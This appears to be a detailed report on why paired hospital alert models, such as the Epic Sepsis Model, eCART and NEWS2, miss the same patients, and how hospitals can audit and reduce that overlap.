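The largest paired comparisons of AI models come from public leaderboards for language models, where researchers can download each model's answer to every question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models on two of these leaderboards and on a task of rating job applicants. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, a pair gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

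The 60% figure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it is not a joint miss rate. It also has no direct equivalent on a ward, where an alert model can miss a patient only by not alerting, so two models that miss the same patient always "agree".

Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Two models from Google and Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A hospital that buys from two vendors therefore can't assume that it has two different models.

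The study's hiring simulation is closer to the either-model rule. Each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. With 20 firms, independent rankings would leave 0.3% of applicants without an interview (0.75 to the 20th power), but about 20% got none. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom every model rightly ranked low, so shared error may not explain all of the 20%.

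Goel and colleagues studied how the similarity of models' mistakes relates to accuracy in 130 language models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Their measure extends error consistency by distinguishing between different wrong answers and accounting for each model's confidence. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so question difficulty probably explains little of this trend.

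If alert models follow the same trend, better models could have more strongly correlated misses and still be the better pair. Suppose two models each miss 40% of deteriorating patients, and 20% are missed by both. After improvements, each model misses 20%, and 10% are missed by both. The joint miss rate has halved, although it is now 2.5 times what it would be if the misses were independent, up from 1.25 times. The second model still catches half of the patients the first one misses.

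In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which pairs of models will fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers when it processed them together. Texts with common patterns compress better together. The researchers then removed the part of the result that came from the answers using similar characters, leaving the part that came from the order of those characters.

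Pairs with more distinct patterns tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten separate tests, after adjustment for accuracy and for similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between distinctness and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). Shared failure, corrected for chance, was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. The relationship is consistent but weak, and Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing a more distinct pair makes a system more reliable. Alert models produce scores instead of text, so a hospital couldn't apply the method directly. A hospital also has less need to predict joint misses, because it can count them.

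Models trained on tables of numbers are more like alert models. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types, including linear regression, boosted trees and neural networks, to predict California house prices from the same data. The errors of every pair were positively correlated. House prices are very different from patient data, but the result fits the rest of the evidence. A hospital should expect two alert models to share more misses than they would if their errors were independent, but it can't use these studies to determine how many more.

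Errors in the outcome labels can inflate the number of patients both models appear to miss. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its language models got wrong. For some of these questions, the error was in the test. Similarly, if a hospital counts a planned transfer to intensive care after surgery as a deterioration, the patient may appear as a joint miss even though both models were right not to alert. Reviewers should read the charts of the patients in the "neither" cell before attributing the misses to the models.

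### An audit designed for a clinician and a model

Amoei and colleagues propose a way for a hospital to measure error overlap before it adopts a language model as a check on diagnoses. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators judge both against a standard chosen in advance. They sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. They report results separately for each kind of case, with a stricter limit for those where an error could do serious harm.

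In the paper's invented example, the audit finds shared errors in 1.5% of cases, about twice the 0.71% that independence predicts. The suggested limit is 1.2 times the predicted rate, or about 0.86%, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5% lies just above it. If an interval includes the limit, the hospital has to review more cases or restrict where it uses the model.

That test is very hard to pass, even for a pair with truly independent errors. Amoei and colleagues calculate that such a pair would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, because the whole confidence interval has to lie below the limit. In 1,000 cases, the pair would be expected to share about seven errors but can pass only with two or fewer. In 20,000 cases, it would be expected to share about 142 and can pass with up to about 145 (these cut-offs are calculated).

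### Adapting the audit to two alert models

The hospital can use the same paired records to compare adding a second alert model with lowering the first model's alert threshold, rather than to test whether the two models' misses are independent.

The four groups also have different consequences. Under the either-model rule, a miss by model B alone doesn't undo a correct alert, because model A still calls the clinician. By contrast, when a language model advises a clinician, its mistakes can lead the clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis. B does harm through its false alerts, so the audit has to include patients who never deteriorated and count those for whom only B alerted.

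The audit would then follow these steps:

1. Fix both models' versions and thresholds, and the time limits for a catch.
2. Run both models on every patient, with each model's alerts stored separately.
3. Have reviewers confirm the deteriorations without knowing which model alerted.
4. Fill in the paired table, then count the false alerts that only model B raised.
5. Compare model B's extra catches and extra false alerts with those from lowering model A's threshold.

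The number of patients needed depends mainly on how many deteriorations model A misses, since only those patients show what model B adds. At the rates in the Yale New Haven data, 1,000 stays would include about 46 deteriorations, and eCART would miss about 11 of them. That is far too few to estimate the share of eCART's misses that NEWS also misses. If NEWS missed eight of the 11, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 90%.

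An average campus in that data had about 510 deteriorations a year, and eCART missed about 120 of them. To match the gain from lowering eCART's threshold from 97 to 94, NEWS would have to catch about 32% of eCART's misses. If a year's audit finds that NEWS catches half, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%, so NEWS clearly catches more than the lower threshold would. If the audit finds 30%, the interval runs from about 23% to 39%, and the hospital can't tell which option catches more. One year of data from one campus can be enough when the difference is large, but smaller differences require several campuses or more time. A small hospital could pool its table with those of similar hospitals, provided they use the same models and thresholds.

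### Running the second model silently

A hospital can fill in the paired table before model B adds any alerts for staff. It runs model B silently, storing its scores without showing them to anyone, while model A keeps alerting clinicians. The Epic model in the Tufts study ran this way. Amoei and colleagues advise buyers to get a contract that guarantees a silent trial and access to the logs needed to compare errors, because otherwise the hospital may have only the vendor's summary.

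Model A's live alerts distort the table somewhat. Suppose 60 patients would deteriorate without any help. Model A alerts for 40 of them, and clinicians prevent 10 of those deteriorations. The table then contains 50 patients, of whom A missed 20, so A's miss rate appears to be 40% when it is really 33%. The joint miss rate and the correlation coefficient are also distorted. But all 20 patients A missed are still in the table, because A sent no alerts that could have led clinicians to help them. The share of A's misses that B catches is still a fair estimate, which is another reason to prefer it.

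A silent trial can't show how staff would respond to the extra alerts. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat their audit once clinicians are using the model, and a hospital comparing two models should likewise repeat the comparison once staff receive the alerts. Some patients whom only model B flags will deteriorate during the silent trial, while staff can't see its alerts, so the hospital should decide beforehand how many of A's misses it needs to see and end the trial when it has seen them.

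### Repeating the audit after updates

A vendor's update can raise a model's sensitivity but leave it catching fewer of the patients that the other model misses. Suppose model A misses 20 of 50 deteriorating patients. An update lets model B catch 30 of the 50 instead of 25, but the number that both models miss rises from 14 to 17, so B adds three patients to A's catches instead of six. A hospital that checked only sensitivity would see an improvement. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift, and they want a new audit after every material version change, with named people who have the power to pause the tool.

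An update to model A, or a new threshold for either model, can change the table just as much. Waiting a year for new results after each change would be impractical, especially where vendors update often. If the vendor allows it, the hospital can run the new version on last year's stored records and compare the paired tables within days. Each score should use only the data that was in the record at that time, since a blood result that arrived an hour later would make the new version look better than it is. A shorter silent run could then check for problems with live data.

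Routine monitoring becomes harder once model B's alerts are live. Amoei and colleagues would treat a fall in the number of errors the model catches as a warning sign. On a ward, that number could also fall because the alerts work. If B flags a patient whom A missed and a clinician treats her in time, she never deteriorates, so the table doesn't include her or count B's catch. Patients whom both models miss are still counted, so the pair can appear to be getting worse while helping more people. To correct for this, reviewers would have to examine patients who received urgent treatment after an alert from B and judge which would otherwise have deteriorated. Those judgements are uncertain, so the silent trial is probably the best measurement of overlap the hospital will get for that version of the model.

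## How shared data and shared assumptions silence both models

A paired table shows how many patients both models miss but not why, and whether buying from another vendor will help depends on the reason. If nobody has measured a patient's breathing since midnight, every model that depends on her breathing rate has the same gap, whoever built it. If the first model needs a blood test that the laboratory hasn't finished, a second model that doesn't use the test may still alert. The beta-factor model combines all such common causes into one number, so a hospital has to trace them separately.

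### Measurements that are missing, late or wrong

On a ward where nurses take vital signs every six hours, a nurse may decide not to wake a sleeping patient for the 4 a.m. round. If the patient has started breathing faster since 10 p.m., neither alert model will receive the new rate until 10 a.m. If the nurse counted his breathing at 4 a.m. and entered it at 5:30, both models would receive it an hour and a half late instead of six hours late. Skipped measurements mostly affect patients who looked well at the last round, since nurses measure the others more often.

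Blank fields can do similar harm. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. If a record didn't say how much oxygen a patient was receiving, the software treated the patient as breathing room air. A patient on oxygen whose nurse left the field blank would therefore appear to be maintaining his saturation without help. NEWS2 gives points for extra oxygen, so an automated NEWS2 score that did the same would also be too low.

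Late blood tests leave a larger gap. Epic advises hospitals to discard version 2's scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if there is no complete blood count (a count of the cells in a blood sample), because it found those scores too variable. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Following Epic's advice, they left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis encounters at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 15.4% at Oregon Health & Science University, 20.0% at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. In total, it removed roughly 1,670 of 9,070 sepsis encounters (calculated).

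The 60% sensitivity in that study covers only the patients who were not excluded. If the excluded patients count as misses, sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan (calculated).

How much a second model could add at Michigan depends on whether it also needs a blood count. If it does, the pair can't catch more than 70% of sepsis patients. Suppose each model catches 60% of the patients who have a usable score, and their misses are independent among those patients. The pair then catches 59% of all sepsis patients. If the second model instead needed no blood count and caught 60% of all sepsis patients, the pair would catch 77%, again assuming independent misses. That figure is optimistic, because such a model might have only one set of vital signs to work with in the first hour. The benefit to patients could also be small, since emergency staff may already be examining them.

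Some sepsis models don't need blood tests. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, describe one that uses only six vital signs. Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had no first-hour restriction. Wong and colleagues left the same patients out of its results to keep the comparison fair, so the study doesn't show whether version 1 would have caught any of them. All four health systems were running version 1 silently, so they could check their own records to find out.

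A second vendor's model can therefore cover for a late laboratory result if it doesn't use that result. It is unlikely to cover for missing vital signs, which Gao and colleagues list first among typical sepsis-model inputs and which make up nearly all of NEWS2.

### Pulse oximeters that read too high

A measurement can also arrive on time but be wrong in the same direction for a whole group of patients. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, estimates oxygen saturation from how much red and infrared light the blood absorbs. It tends to read too high in people with darker skin, so their readings may look safe even when they are short of oxygen.

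In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, Sjoding and colleagues (2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in adults receiving oxygen. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%. Saturation was that low in 12% of measurements in Black patients and 4% in White patients at the University of Michigan, and in 17% and 6% in a second group from several hospitals (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). Together, the two groups included 1,326 Black and 8,675 White patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021).

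Most later research agrees. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* also found more hidden low oxygen in Black patients, in a study of veterans on general wards, which is closer to the setting of alert models. The review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* found that oximeters were more likely to read too high in darker skin in 30 of 44 studies, though often by a small amount. But *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a study of one device at one hospital, found only differences within the device's expected error.

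Recorded race, which some studies rely on, is only a rough substitute for skin colour. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer in 903 intensive care patients in England and tested five fingertip oximeters on them. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements in darker skin, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% in lighter skin. The NHS had supplied these devices for home use during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the study didn't test the hospital monitors that staff used for treatment decisions, so the percentages may not apply to a ward.

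An average difference of about one percentage point can decide whether a patient crosses a threshold. On the NEWS2 chart, a saturation of 91% scores 3 points and 92% scores 2. If a patient's other readings add up to 2 points, reading 92% instead of 91% lowers the total from 5 to 4, which is below the threshold for an urgent assessment by the medical team. A machine-learned score that uses saturation also receives the 92%. Its other inputs, such as a rising breathing rate, may partly make up for the error. But if its developers trained it mostly on patients with lighter skin, they fitted it to more accurate readings.

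Buying from another vendor doesn't remove this cause, because both models take oxygen saturation from the same oximeter clip. Checking each model's accuracy by race may not expose it. Wong and colleagues found no racial group for which version 2 did notably worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest. But their definition of sepsis uses an organ-failure score that includes how well the lungs supply oxygen. If a hospital fills in that part from oximeter readings, a patient with a falsely high reading may not count as septic, and the model's failure to flag that patient would then not be counted as a miss.

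Black patients whose true saturation is near a threshold are most at risk. The meta-analysis *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that Asian, Latino and Indigenous patients probably also have hidden low oxygen more often than White patients, though less often than Black patients. It finds the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about how far this leads to unequal outcomes.

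### Labels that depend on a clinician's suspicion

Developers train a sepsis model on past patients labeled as having sepsis or not, and they usually assign these labels by applying a rule to each patient's record. Under the Sepsis-3 rule, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsened around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received antibiotics, with at least two doses planned or given.

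A septic patient whom nobody suspected, perhaps an elderly patient who is confused but has no fever, therefore gets the label "no sepsis". A model trained on such labels learns to give similar patients low scores, and a second vendor that uses the same labeling rule trains its model on the same mistake.

The rule also ties the time of onset to what clinicians do. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this matters for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They found the model's highest score for each stay three times, each time ignoring scores after a different point. The third point was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds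 up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the hospital's alert threshold, version 1 flagged about 2,980 of the septic patients at some point in their stay, but only about 750 before a clinician had acted (calculated). An AUC of 0.47 is no better than chance. The usual practice of counting scores up to the sepsis criteria doesn't solve the problem, because in 85% of the septic stays the first order came before the patient met those criteria. The problem doesn't show up in the AUC, which doesn't record when an alarm came. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, found the same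 weakness in tests of monitors for language models.

This is partly because version 1 used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to start treatment could raise the score. Performance fell most when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before the order for a blood culture (AUC 0.53), which clinicians may request when they strongly suspect sepsis. It hardly fell when they counted only scores from before the order for fluids (AUC 0.61).

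Removing the orders from the inputs didn't solve the problem. Kamran and colleagues built their own simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUC was 0.60 using only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.51 using only scores from before the first order. Part of the drop occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, and because an earlier cutoff leaves fewer scores from which to take the highest.

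The two models came from different developers and used different inputs, but both did about as well as chance in the hours when an alert would have been most useful. Kamran and colleagues don't report how many patients both models missed. Two such models could still alert for different patients, but any extra cases the second model caught would be largely luck, and it would flag patients without sepsis about as readily as those with it.

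The labels help explain why different models share this weakness. In the version of Sepsis-3 that Dutta and colleagues used, onset is the time of the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic. A model trained to predict onset is therefore partly trained to predict when a clinician will order one of them. The best predictors of that order include the clinician's own earlier steps, such as a lactate test or an extra set of vital signs. Two vendors can use different mathematics and still produce models that give low scores until a clinician is worried and high scores afterward.

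The label may also come later than clinicians would start treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). Clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a survey case than on a busy ward, so the true gap could be smaller.

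Live alerts can make one model depend on the other. If model A alerts and the doctor responds by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to get a sepsis label. A vendor that later tunes model B on those records is partly training it to agree with model A. Wong and colleagues caution that live alerts may also have influenced the orders that defined sepsis in their own study. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 went live, which suggests that the effect was small there.

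### Version 2 and other definitions of sepsis

Newer results are better. Version 2's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 across the four health systems to 0.80–0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For patients the model correctly flagged, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis.

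Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently, so its alerts couldn't influence anyone's orders. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC didn't fall when they stopped the evaluation at the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped at the first lactate order. That drop matters because lactate was the first order in 47% of the septic stays that Kamran and colleagues studied. Version 2 still seems to depend on clinicians' actions much less than version 1 did, though the dependence may not be negligible. Hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that every sepsis model merely reflects what clinicians have already done.

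None of these tests can show what happens to patients whom clinicians never suspected, because the labels leave them out. A different definition might include some of them. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and found 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under one for hospital quality reporting. The hospital quality definition sets onset at the time of abnormal vital signs or blood results together with organ dysfunction, so the timing depends less on treatment orders. Two vendors that choose different definitions therefore train their models on different groups of patients.

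A second vendor's sepsis model probably won't remove this common cause if it also uses Sepsis-3 labels. A model trained to predict death or transfer to intensive care has a better chance, because a patient with unsuspected sepsis who dies on the ward counts as a deterioration. Transfers still depend partly on what clinicians notice and whether a bed is free. NEWS2 has no training labels, though the experts who chose its points could share the profession's blind spots.

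### Patients who are rare in the training data

Models learn little about patients who rarely appear in the data. The encounters at Mass General Brigham included 1,397 hospital stays by obstetric patients, and only one met the Sepsis-3 definition. The health system had trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters. If those encounters were similar, the training data contained only one or two septic obstetric patients, far too few for a model to learn what sepsis looks like in pregnancy, when a faster pulse can be normal.

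The evidence suggests that sepsis is harder to detect in patients who develop it on a ward than in those who arrive with it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, AUCs were lower at the two sites where less than half of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. They were 0.82 at Michigan (39% of cases) and 0.85 at Oregon (44%), compared with 0.90 at Emory (72%) and 0.92 at MetroHealth (60%). Dutta and colleagues found the same pattern within one health system, where predictions for the next eight hours had an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

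Dutta and colleagues point out that nearly all intensive care patients are at high risk, which makes them harder to tell apart, so too few examples may not be the main reason. Either way, ward patients are likely to be harder than emergency patients for both of a hospital's models, and joint misses will be concentrated among ward patients, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts.

A second vendor's model can help with patients who are rare at one group of hospitals but common at another, though not much with patients who are rare everywhere. A model trained in a city with many sickle cell patients might detect deterioration that a model trained elsewhere misses. Local tuning can undo this advantage. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned version 2 on their own past patients. If a hospital lets two vendors tune their models on the same records, each model will probably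 fit the hospital's patients better, but both will have been tuned on the same few examples of its unusual cases.

### When the patients change

The COVID-19 pandemic brought hospitals many patients with a disease that no model's training data included. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier research that found a large difference in the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts between patients with and without COVID-19, although its AUC was similar in both groups.

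Those two findings are compatible because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose a new disease raises every infected patient's score by 5 points. Their ranking stays the same, so the AUC within that group doesn't change. But the alert threshold at Michigan was 6 on a scale of 0 to 100, so many patients who would otherwise score 2 or 3 would now pass it.

A second model would probably have shifted in the same direction. COVID-19 makes people breathe faster and lowers their oxygen, and eCART and NEWS2 also use both readings. At first, both models send far more alerts, but they can end up silenced if the hospital raises both thresholds to reduce the number or turns the alerts off. They can also be effectively silenced if staff get so many alerts that they stop answering them.

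A change in treatment could keep both models from alerting. If a hospital began giving many more patients a drug that slows the heart, fewer of those who deteriorated would have a fast pulse. They would score fewer points on NEWS2, and a learned score that relies on heart rate would also be lower until its developers retrained it.

Monitoring how often the two models disagree may not reveal such a change, because they may disagree no more often than before if both start missing the same patients. Another vendor's model removes this common cause only if it relies on measurements the change doesn't affect. A vendor that retrains more often could at least shorten the period in which both models are wrong.

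### One platform under both models

Even two models with no inputs in common may depend on the same equipment. A nurse enters a vital sign into the electronic record, which sends it to the computer that runs the model. If the score is high enough, a messaging system sends an alert to a clinician's phone. A failure at any point that both models share stops both sets of alerts.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Researchers estimated the effect on American hospitals by regularly probing their internet-connected systems, and found interruptions at 759 or more hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. Dr. Jayne's health technology column *EPtalk by Dr. Jayne 7/24/25* (2025) reports that the researchers examined 2,200 hospitals,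 so about a third had some disruption. The column adds that 239 of the disrupted services directly supported patient care, including platforms for patient monitoring, laboratory results, documentation and pharmacy.

On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals had noticed little or no effect, while others had trouble with medical technology and communications, and some had to delay, divert or cancel procedures. Probes from outside the hospitals can't show how many alert models stopped. But alert models rely on documentation systems for vital signs and laboratory systems for blood results, and systems of both kinds went down.

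An outage differs from the other common causes because it affects every patient in the hospital, including those who would have been easy to catch. In the Yale New Haven data, about ten patients deteriorated a day across the seven campuses. In the example where NEWS misses 70% of the deteriorations that eCART misses, the pair catches about eight of those ten, so a day without either model would mean about eight more missed patients. On ordinary days, the pair misses between one and two patients, or roughly 600 a year (all calculated). A one-day outage is serious, but it adds little to the yearly total of missed patients.

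A partial failure that nobody notices can do more harm than a complete one. Suppose the connection between the laboratory and the electronic record breaks on a Friday evening. Both models continue to produce scores every few minutes, using Friday's blood results or none, and the screens look normal. Staff would check patients more often if they knew the models were down, but here they have no reason to. Patients whose problems appear first in blood tests, such as those with failing kidneys, would be harmed most.

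A second vendor's model offers little protection if it runs on the same kind of server with the same security software and sends its alerts through the same paging system. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers elsewhere, a crash at the hospital might leave the model working but without new data. To keep alerts coming, the second model needs its own source of readings and its own way to reach a clinician, which using a different vendor does not by itself provide.

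### Corrupted and manipulated inputs

False data can also enter the record through a software fault or a deliberate act. A faulty update might attach one patient's readings to another patient, or someone with access to the record or the devices that feed it might alter readings. Both models can then work exactly as their developers intended and still fail to alert, so testing each one separately on sound data wouldn't reveal the weakness.

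Deliberate changes to patient data are harder to guard against than accidental errors. A typing error usually affects one reading, and the others may still raise the patient's score above the alert threshold. Someone who wanted to hide a deterioration could change several readings so that they fit together. Because eCART and NEWS2 depend heavily on the same few vital signs, changes that prevented an alert from one would probably prevent an alert from the other. Someone could also make many healthy patients look ill, so that true alerts were hard to find among the false ones.

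A second vendor's model protects patients against a wrong number in the record only if it uses data that the same fault or person can't affect. Otherwise, staff could mistake the silence of two models for confirmation that a patient is well. A nurse who counts the patient's breaths at the bedside can discover that the recorded breathing rate is wrong.

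## Whether two models can be made to fail differently

Two alert models can miss different patients only if something they depend on is different. A hospital can choose a second model that uses a different method, predicts a different event or takes in different data, and developers can train a pair to disagree. The hospital can also let people call the team without waiting for a model's alert.

### Another method or vendor

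Running a point score such as NEWS2 beside a machine-learned score protects patients against faults that affect only one of them. A vendor's bad update to the learned score doesn't affect NEWS2, and neither do wrong labels in the training data, because NEWS2 isn't trained. The two scores can also treat the same readings differently. If a patient's breathing rate rises from 12 to 20 overnight, NEWS2 gives no points because both rates are in its normal range, while a learned score that includes trends may go up. If few young patients with a fast pulse deteriorated in the training data, a learned score may stay low for such a patient, but NEWS2 ignores age and gives the usual points.

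Using different methods helps only when they tend to fail on different patients, as Littlewood and Miller's formula implies, but a missing or wrong reading makes every score that uses it more likely to fail on that patient.

### Another target

A hospital could pair a general deterioration model with one that predicts sepsis. This makes the sepsis labels less of a shared cause of failure, but the two models still use much the same inputs. Most sepsis alerts use vital signs and laboratory results, according to *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, an article on AI tools for nurses, and so do most deterioration models.

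A narrow target also limits how many extra patients the second model can catch. Suppose 40 of 100 deteriorating patients have sepsis, and the general model misses 16 of them and 24 of the other 60, which is 40% of each group. A sepsis model that catches half of the 16 adds eight patients. It may also alert for a few of the 24, since bleeding can cause the same fast pulse as infection, but its developers didn't train it to find them. A second general model that caught just a quarter of the 40 missed patients would add ten. The sepsis model's alert does point the clinician towards a particular treatment, an advantage these counts leave out.

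### Training two models to disagree

Developers can train models together and reward them for differing. In negative correlation learning, which *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) credits to Liu and Yao, they do this through the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one model and one patient, the loss can take this form:

loss = (f − y)² − λ(f − F)²

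Here f is the model's output, y is the outcome (1 if the patient deteriorated, 0 if not), and F is the average output of the models being trained. The first term penalizes a wrong output, and the second rewards distance from the average. The developers choose λ. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training, and a higher λ gives more weight to distance from the average (*A hybrid ensemble method with negative correlation learning for regression*, 2021).

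The table shows three invented pairs of outputs for a patient who deteriorated.

| Outputs of models A and B | Average output | Mean squared error of the two models | Squared error of the average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

At λ = 1, the mean loss of the two models equals the squared error of their average output, so all three pairs get the same loss. The models in the last pair are on average twice as inaccurate as those in the first, but training does nothing to correct this, which is how the method can make individual models less accurate.

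Spreading the two outputs apart around the same average does no harm in a system that averages them. But under the either-model rule, a call depends on the higher output. With an alert threshold of 0.7, outputs of 0.6 and 0.6 miss a patient whom 0.8 and 0.4 would catch. The same spread also causes false alerts in patients who stay well. Outputs of 0.4 and 0.4 produce no alert, but 0.75 and 0.05 produce one, even though they have the same average and the same mean loss at λ = 1. A hospital could therefore catch more patients but also get more false alerts, much as if it had lowered a threshold.

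Disagreement between models also has a mathematical limit. *Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) proves that the average correlation among the outputs of N models can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), which is −1 for two models and −0.5 for three. Accurate models can differ even less. If two models' outputs each have a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62 (calculated). Alert models are much less accurate than that, so they have more room to differ.

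Liu and Yao's method is better suited to predicting a quantity than a yes-or-no outcome. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls the early penalty terms unfit for classification and describes a later method, AdaBoost.NC, that changes the weights of the training examples instead. *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) adapts the loss, splitting the usual classification loss into each network's own error and a measure of how closely the networks' outputs are related. Neither paper concerns alert models, so a hospital would have to measure the benefits and drawbacks on its own patients.

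Rival vendors are unlikely to train their models together. A more practical plan is to leave model A unchanged and train model B with extra weight on the patients A missed. Model B might then have a lower overall sensitivity than an ordinary model but catch more of A's misses. This requires many missed patients. An average Yale New Haven campus had about 120 eCART misses a year, which is few for a model with dozens of inputs, though all seven campuses together had 3,982 over the study. Extra weight can't help with patients whose records contain no sign of trouble, so the next step is to give model B different records.

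### Messages between staff

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, nurses and doctors send each other short text messages by pager. Two studies there used these pages to predict deterioration, defined as a rapid response call, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest on a ward. The models convert the text of each page into numbers and process the pages in order, along with their timing.

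Steitz, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, used records from 136,778 hospital stays. Six hours before a deterioration, their model had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the Epic Deterioration Index and 0.66 for NEWS. It caught 59% of deteriorations with a positive predictive value of 19%, while the Epic index caught 51% with a value of 14%.

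*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (Arvelo, Shipley and colleagues, 2026) reports less impressive figures than the earlier study. Its model made a prediction after each new page, using only the ten most recent pages. The earlier model had used every page sent up to discharge for patients who stayed well, so it may have learned that pages about going home meant low risk. A live model wouldn't have those pages yet, so the 2026 results are the better guide to what a ward could expect.

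| Prediction window | AUC, messages alone | AUC, Epic Deterioration Index | AUC, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 24 hours | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The message model was less accurate than the Epic index in every window, but combining them did slightly better than the index alone. In the 12-hour window, at thresholds that gave each about 98% specificity, the message model caught 14% of deteriorations, the index 17% and the combination 25%. Arvelo and colleagues highlight the six-hour window, where they report 27% for the combination and 18% for the index. But their six-hour sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value for the combination are identical to those for messages alone, which may be an error.

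Arvelo and colleagues combined the scores by logistic regression rather than using the either-model rule. A patient with a high message score and a low Epic score might get a combined score below the threshold, so combining the scores can lose an alert that one model would have sent. Their study also lacks a paired table. They found a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' predictions and took it as a sign that the models pick up different things. This is encouraging, but most of those predictions concern patients who stayed well, so the correlation doesn't show how many deteriorating patients both models missed.

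Adding a model that reads messages removes some common causes of failure. It can work when a blood test is late, and a nurse's message that a patient is struggling to breathe may correct for a falsely high oximeter reading. In the 2023 study, the message model did better on rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, while the vital-sign scores did better on cardiac arrests. This is a weak sign that the two kinds of model miss different patients.

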